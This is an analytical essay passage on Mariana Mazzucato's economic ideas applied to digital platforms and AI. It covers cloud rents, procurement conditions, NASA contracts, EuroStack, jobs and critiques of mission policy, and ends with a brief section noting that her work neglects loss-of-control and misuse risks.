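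The Vodafone clause is the part of the experiment closest to Mazzucato's other work, since it attaches a condition to public money. Barcelona could make demands of Vodafone because the city was a customer, but it had no such hold over Google or Facebook, and DECODE did not open up any of the data they held. Mazzucato praised Barcelona on the *Odd Lots* podcast in May 2026 for bringing hackers into city government, according to a summary of the episode, *Mariana Mazzucato Thinks We Need More Moonshots* (2026). A city probably needs their technical skill to set conditions like Vodafone's, because it has to know what data to ask for.

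### Cloud computing and the size of AI rents

Mazzucato's February 2025 column extends the argument to AI, beginning with computing power. Even if AI cost nothing to build, she writes in the PubAffairs Bruxelles reprint, developers would still need the cloud platforms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google to run it. Those three companies could therefore collect rent from an AI company whatever its product was like, as Amazon does from its sellers.

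There is good evidence of dependence on cloud providers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider in a year. Charges for moving data out and technical differences between the platforms discouraged switching. Cloud services differ from Amazon's marketplace, though, because three large companies compete for AI customers, and a big AI developer can bargain in a way that a small seller cannot. Mazzucato wondered whether DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just matched leading models with much less computing power, might reduce the cloud companies' power, but she thought it too early to tell.

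She also worries that AI companies will follow the platforms and start to sell attention. She says they might charge for things such as privacy, freedom from advertising and a basic listing for a small business. Strauss argued in 2024 that chatbots were not yet profitable and that their makers would have to degrade quality to make them so. That doesn't follow, since the makers could also raise prices or cut costs, and many users already pay a subscription. But the risk is real. In early 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, which it labels and keeps apart from the answers. Amazon labels its advertisements too. Someone who receives a single answer from a chatbot also has no list of organic results to compare it with, so the rent would be harder to detect than on Amazon.

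According to the summary of her *Odd Lots* interview, Mazzucato put the rents of the big AI companies at "trillions, not billions". This cannot be an annual figure, because Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together made about $310 billion in net profit from all their businesses in 2024. Trillions is roughly the scale of the companies' market value, which reflects the profits investors expect in future. Nobody yet knows how much of that profit will arrive or how much of it will be rent. The clearest large profits from AI so far have gone to Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, and her theory of attention barely applies to a chipmaker.

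She was more persuasive there when she said that the companies use their wealth to draw researchers out of universities and government, which leaves the state less able to regulate them. In her column she had asked what would happen when five private companies held most of the technical knowledge. She also described "bots fighting bots" in American health care, where start-ups use AI to help hospitals claim money while insurers use it to refuse the claims. The two may cancel out and benefit only the people who sell the bots. This is a better example of extraction than the trillions, because it is a specific activity that can be profitable without making any patient healthier.

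### Feudalism, free services and innovation

Mazzucato has called the platforms' business model "digital feudalism" since 2019. She argues that platforms live off what they take from users and suppliers, much as medieval lords lived off what they took from people who could not leave their land.

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on the politics of technology, attacked the comparison with feudalism in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), an essay in New Left Review that names Mazzucato among those who use such language. He argues that these companies are ordinary capitalists. Google spends heavily to produce search results and makes money by selling advertisers access to the people who use them. In his view, capitalism has always involved taking wealth as well as producing it, so evidence of taking in Silicon Valley does not show that another system has replaced capitalism. He also thinks that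 calling the practice feudal makes ordinary capitalism look better than it was, by implying that it was free of such taking.

Morozov is right about the feudal label, and Mazzucato's own description of feudalism supports him. She told Andersen that feudalism meant "lots of inertia" and that innovation set capitalism apart. Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres are not inert. Her claims about rankings and captive sellers do not depend on the word, and they would be easier to discuss without it, because one can try to measure a rent.

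Users may also be getting a good deal. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) offered people money to give up online services and found that the typical Facebook user wanted about $48 to go without it for a month, far more than Facebook earned from that user in advertising. But people may overestimate how much they would miss it. When Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks, the participants became slightly happier and used it less afterwards. Even a large benefit to users does not rule out rent. A water company can overcharge households even though clean water is worth far more to them than their bills.

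Separating rent from the reward for a better product is harder. An American judge faced the problem in August 2024, when he ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. He found that Google had the best search engine, but also that it had paid Apple and other companies $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default on phones and browsers. Some of Google's profit therefore rewards good engineering and some comes from controlling the places where people begin to search. Even a long trial with access to the company's records did not establish how much comes from each. Mazzucato's disclosure rules would give regulators better figures, but regulators would still have to decide how large a reward an innovator needs and for how long.

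## Government steering of AI

In 2021 Kurt Andersen asked Mazzucato whether governments had seized on AI as an unrealistic cure-all. She replied that AI was a general-purpose technology and "not a mission in and of itself". According to Aventine's transcript, she thought of it as an input into almost everything people do rather than as a sector.

This rules out a common kind of AI policy, in which a government decides it wants a bigger AI industry and gives money to AI companies. Mazzucato complained to Andersen that many industrial strategies are just lists of sectors to fund. She wants the government to choose a problem first and then ask what AI could do about it. A health minister who wanted earlier cancer diagnoses might pay for software that reads scans, but might also find that the money would do more good if spent on radiologists. Mazzucato rejects economic growth as a mission for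 a similar reason. "Growth is the result," she told Oli Dugmore (2026) for *Mariana Mazzucato, rockstar economist*, a profile in the New Statesman.

Some useful spending fits this rule badly. A public computing centre might help cancer researchers, weather forecasters and linguists without being essential to any of them, so no single mission would pay for it. AI also creates problems of its own. After interviewing Mazzucato in May 2026, the hosts of the Odd Lots podcast wondered whether AI might need a dedicated mission after all, according to a summary of the episode.

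### Conditions on public money

A government can pursue a mission through grants, loans and purchases. Purchases give it the most money to direct, since procurement takes up roughly 30% of government budgets. A health service that followed Mazzucato's advice would ask companies to halve the wait for scan results without missing more tumours, rather than order a thousand licences for a named AI product. It would let companies propose different methods, and it would pay for the result.

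Her clearest example of how not to buy such technology is Palantir, an American data and analytics company. In her January 2026 column on Davos, Mazzucato recounts how it offered its services free to Britain's National Health Service during the pandemic. Palantir's UK chief later compared the offer to a magazine's trial subscription. The company now holds NHS contracts worth more than £330 million and a new £240 million defence contract, which it won without competition. The defence ministry admits that changing supplier would mean rebuilding its entire data architecture. Mazzucato wants such contracts to require the supplier to build up the government's own capability, a condition that is easiest to secure before a free trial begins, when the government can still refuse the service.

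In the same column, Mazzucato contrasts the voluntary pledges of Davos with examples of binding conditions. Britain put £65.5 million into the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine and required the company to forgo profit during the pandemic. Chile makes lithium miners invest in local processing. She also says that the US CHIPS Act made its semiconductor funding conditional on limits to share buybacks, but this overstates the requirement. The act barred companies from spending the grants themselves on buybacks, while the Commerce Department only gave preference to applicants who promised to limit buybacks made with their other money.

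### NASA's contracts and German steel

Mazzucato's main model for procurement is the Apollo programme. She has said that NASA moved from "cost-plus" contracts, which repay a company's costs and add a fee, to fixed-price ones that left the company free to find the best solution. She told Andersen that the contracts had a "no excess profits clause".

NASA's largest contracts were not fixed-price. The GAO, the congressional auditor, examined the contracts for the three stages of the Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the moon. NASA at first repaid the contractors' costs and added a fixed fee. It later switched two of the contracts to an incentive fee, which rose or fell with cost, punctuality and performance, but kept the fixed fee on the other because of a number of problems.

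The difference matters when a project runs over budget. Suppose a company expects to spend $100 million and earn a fee of $7 million, but spends $110 million:

| Type of contract | Government pays | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost plus fixed fee | $117 million | $7 million |
| Cost plus incentive fee, losing 20% of any overrun | $115 million | $5 million |
| Fixed price of $107 million | $107 million | Loss of $3 million |

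Nobody had built a moon rocket before, so a company asked for a fixed price would have had to guess the cost, and would have either refused or added a large margin. Much AI research is also hard to price in advance, so a fixed price suits a hospital that wants working software to read scans better than a government that wants a new kind of model.

NASA's incentives also show how a contract condition can reward the wrong thing. NASA added about $26.2 million in bonuses to the contracts for the rocket's first and third stages to speed up delivery, although the rocket could not fly without the second stage, which was at least five months behind. GAO thought the bonuses were unnecessary. NASA disagreed, saying they had reduced costs and made it easier to adjust missions.

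Mazzucato's claim about profits is better supported. A fee agreed in advance limits what a company can earn, and a federal Renegotiation Board had the power to take back excessive profits on defence and space contracts. Her "clause" may refer to this. But companies did not much fear the board. Senator William Proxmire, chairing a U.S. Senate hearing on the board in the 1970s, opened with its failure to take back such profits diligently and effectively.

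Her other model is the German loan that required steelmakers to use less material. She told Andersen that Germany now has the greenest steel sector in the world. The state bank KfW does tie cheap loans to environmental targets, but her claim about the sector is wrong, at least on carbon. Germany makes about 70% of its steel in coal-fired blast furnaces, while the United States makes about 70% in electric furnaces, mostly from scrap, and emits much less carbon per tonne.

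After Mazzucato spoke to Andersen, the German government introduced its most ambitious conditional support, offering steelmakers billions of euros in grants to replace blast furnaces with plants that could run on hydrogen. Thyssenkrupp and Salzgitter accepted and began building. ArcelorMittal dropped its plans in June 2025, forgoing €1.3 billion in public money, because it did not expect to make green steel profitably. Because the grant was conditional, the company could not take the money and carry on as before, but it was still free not to build the plant.

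### Bargaining power and EuroStack

Governments have less to offer AI companies than they had to offer rocket builders. NASA was practically the only customer for moon rockets. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, while four technology companies were expected to invest roughly $725 billion in 2026. A company that can raise that much privately can turn down a grant with awkward conditions. But governments also control building permits, connections to the electricity grid and public data such as health records. AI companies need these, so conditions on them would be harder to refuse.

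Such conditions need accurate numbers. Sam Altman said in 2025 that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.3 millilitres of water, and Google published a figure of 0.26 millilitres for a typical text prompt to Gemini. At that rate a half-litre bottle would cover more than 1,500 queries, so the common claim that a ChatGPT query uses a small bottle of water is far too high for an ordinary query. These are the companies' own figures, and Google's leaves out the water that power stations use. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Pengfei Li and colleagues, 2023) included that water and still estimated that an older model could give 10 to 50 answers per half-litre. Long tasks by AI agents use much more than a single answer. For a town with a new data centre, the total drawn from the local supply in a dry summer is a better basis for a condition than any figure per query.

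Governments could also build some of the infrastructure themselves. In her column for the Paris summit, reprinted by PubAffairs Bruxelles, Mazzucato called EuroStack a potential path forward for Europe. Its best-known version is a 2025 report by Francesca Bria, Barcelona's former technology chief, with Paul Timmers and Fausto Gernone. They proposed European alternatives at every layer, from chips and cloud computing to data and AI, costing about €300 billion over ten years. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested more than that in 2025 alone, so EuroStack could hardly match them at every layer. It might still give hospitals and ministries somewhere else to keep their data, which would help them bargain with these companies.

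EuroStack fits awkwardly with Mazzucato's rule about AI because it is a list of technologies to fund, with no stated problem for them to solve. She wants Europe to govern them "as public goods", but economists use that term for things like street lighting, which one person can use without leaving less for others. A chip can't train two models at once, so someone has to decide who uses it first.

Mazzucato has since moved away from the term "public good". In an interview with the German magazine *Surplus*, Mazzucato (2026) objects that economics treats public goods as a repair for market failure and has no concept of the common good. She defines the common good as a goal that people pursue together, where how they pursue it matters as much as the goal itself. For EuroStack, that would mean deciding publicly which uses deserve scarce computing power.

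### Expertise inside government

All of this requires officials who understand what they are buying. Mazzucato likes to quote Ernest Brackett, NASA's head of procurement in the 1960s, who feared that an agency without its own expertise would be "captured by brochure-manship", meaning it would choose suppliers by their glossy brochures. According to GAO, NASA's own engineers built the first two flight versions of the Saturn V's first stage before contractors built the other thirteen. The engineers could then judge a contractor's excuses from experience.

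Few governments could do the equivalent with a leading AI model. Mazzucato considers the drain of talent to AI companies the most under-discussed change, according to the summary of her *Odd Lots* interview. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, cites studies that found a sharp rise in university AI researchers moving to industry, and a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years.

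No civil service can match what AI companies pay, but it may not have to. Mazzucato points to the Government Digital Service, which built Britain's gov.uk website and attracted good engineers because the work was interesting and visibly useful. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has since hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to test advanced models. Testing models and writing sensible contracts take far fewer people than building models. Keeping AI specialists is harder than hiring them, since every year in government makes them more valuable to the companies.

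### Jobs and reinvested profits

Mazzucato told Andersen that it was "actually not true" that robots are taking people's jobs. Machines have always displaced workers, she said, but for two centuries companies reinvested the profits, and new industries hired people. She thinks this broke down in the 1980s, when companies began to put shareholders first. As evidence, she said that large American companies had spent about $4 trillion in ten years buying back their own shares. She makes a similar complaint about Europe in a 2026 column, *Europe's Largest Companies Now Lend More Than They Invest*.

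Shareholders who sell in a buyback can invest the money in a younger company, which may create more jobs than the old one would have. Reinvestment has also not always helped workers quickly. The economic historian Robert Allen found in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12%, even though industrialists were reinvesting heavily for much of that time. Mazzucato also cites David Ricardo's 1821 chapter on machinery, in which he worried about jobs and retracted his earlier view that machines benefited everyone.

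AI is a hard case for Mazzucato's theory because the companies are reinvesting so heavily. If reinvestment were enough to create jobs, AI should be producing plenty of new work. Building data centres employs builders and electricians, but a finished data centre needs few staff, and companies rent its computing power partly to do work that people used to do. The effect on jobs therefore depends on what companies invest in as well as how much. This fits her general view that governments should care about the direction of investment, and it is a better argument about AI and jobs than the one she gave Andersen.

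Andersen asked whether this time might be different, with machines already doing so many of the good jobs that too few were left. "So maybe?" Mazzucato replied. She granted that this was part of the case for a basic income, then suggested that climate missions could create new skills and jobs. Her "maybe" was wiser than her earlier certainty, since no machine in the past two centuries could learn most office work.

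### The case against missions

Andersen objected that Apollo was a purely technological challenge, and Kara Swisher has also pressed Mazzucato on how social problems differ from a moon landing. Mazzucato agrees that social problems are harder, because they require changes in behaviour and regulation, but says governments should give them the same urgency and money as wars. The main difference, which urgency would not remove, is that everyone could see whether astronauts had reached the moon, while people disagree about what a good school is, and so about whether an AI tutor has improved one.

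*Moonshots and the New Industrial Policy* (2024), edited by Magnus Henrekson, Christian Sandström and Mikael Stenkula, extends this into a general case against missions. The editors argue that missions cannot solve "wicked" problems, which have no agreed definition or end point. They also argue that officials lack the information to choose missions well, that interest groups use missions for their own purposes, and that enthusiasts ignore what the same money could have achieved elsewhere. The last point is especially relevant to AI, because a government that announces a mission to put AI in every classroom has already decided that AI is the answer, and nobody is likely to ask whether smaller classes would have worked better.

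Mazzucato would call that a badly designed mission, and she would be right by her own rule. She also says governments should pick "the willing" rather than winners, which means supporting any company that agrees to work towards the goal on the public's terms. This helps prevent favouritism, but less so in AI, where only a handful of companies may be able to do the work and they will have a strong influence on the terms.

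Dugmore raises a deeper disagreement. Liberal thinkers from Friedrich Hayek to John Rawls worried about states that impose one vision of the good on people who do not share it. Mazzucato's answer is "co-creation", in which governments set goals with the people affected. This makes a mission more legitimate, and residents often know things that officials do not. But it cannot produce agreement where people want incompatible things. If some residents want the police to use facial recognition and others oppose it, one group will still be outvoted.

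Dugmore also asked when failures should count against the theory, since so many governments have adopted its language without obviously delivering its results. Mazzucato replied that she founded her institute partly to tell governments when their policies are not working. The headline of her *Surplus* interview states more bluntly that governments are implementing her ideas wrongly. Her complaint that Britain's Labour Party treated growth as a mission is fair. But if every failure is blamed on bad implementation, none can be evidence against the theory. She could answer this objection by saying in advance what a properly run mission should achieve, by when and at what cost.

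### Loss of control and catastrophic misuse

Many AI researchers worry that people could lose control of advanced AI systems, or that someone could use them to make biological weapons or attack essential infrastructure. Mazzucato discusses neither danger in the Andersen interview or her columns for Paris and Davos. After telling Andersen that "we have to govern that process", she talked about jobs, profits and who decides how AI is used.

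Mazzucato comes closest to discussing misuse in her Paris column, where she criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for hiding what guardrails they have placed on their models and how they enforce their terms of service. But the harms she names there are addictive use, access by children, targeted advertising and pollution. In *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (2024), she and her collaborators on platform rents argued that how companies make money will shape the harm their AI does.

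Financial incentives explain some dangerous behaviour, since a company competing for customers has a reason to cut short its safety tests. They explain less about a system that behaves in ways its makers did not intend, which could happen as easily in a public laboratory as in a private one. Some of Mazzucato's remedies could increase the risk of harm. She hoped that cheaper models like DeepSeek's might weaken the large cloud companies, but a powerful model that anyone can download and run is harder to keep from people who want to misuse it.

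Her methods would still be useful here. A government could make safety tests by outside experts a condition of every public contract, grant and grid connection that an AI company receives. Besides using AI as a tool for other missions, it could fund research into controlling advanced systems as a mission in itself, with a deadline and a test that outsiders could check.
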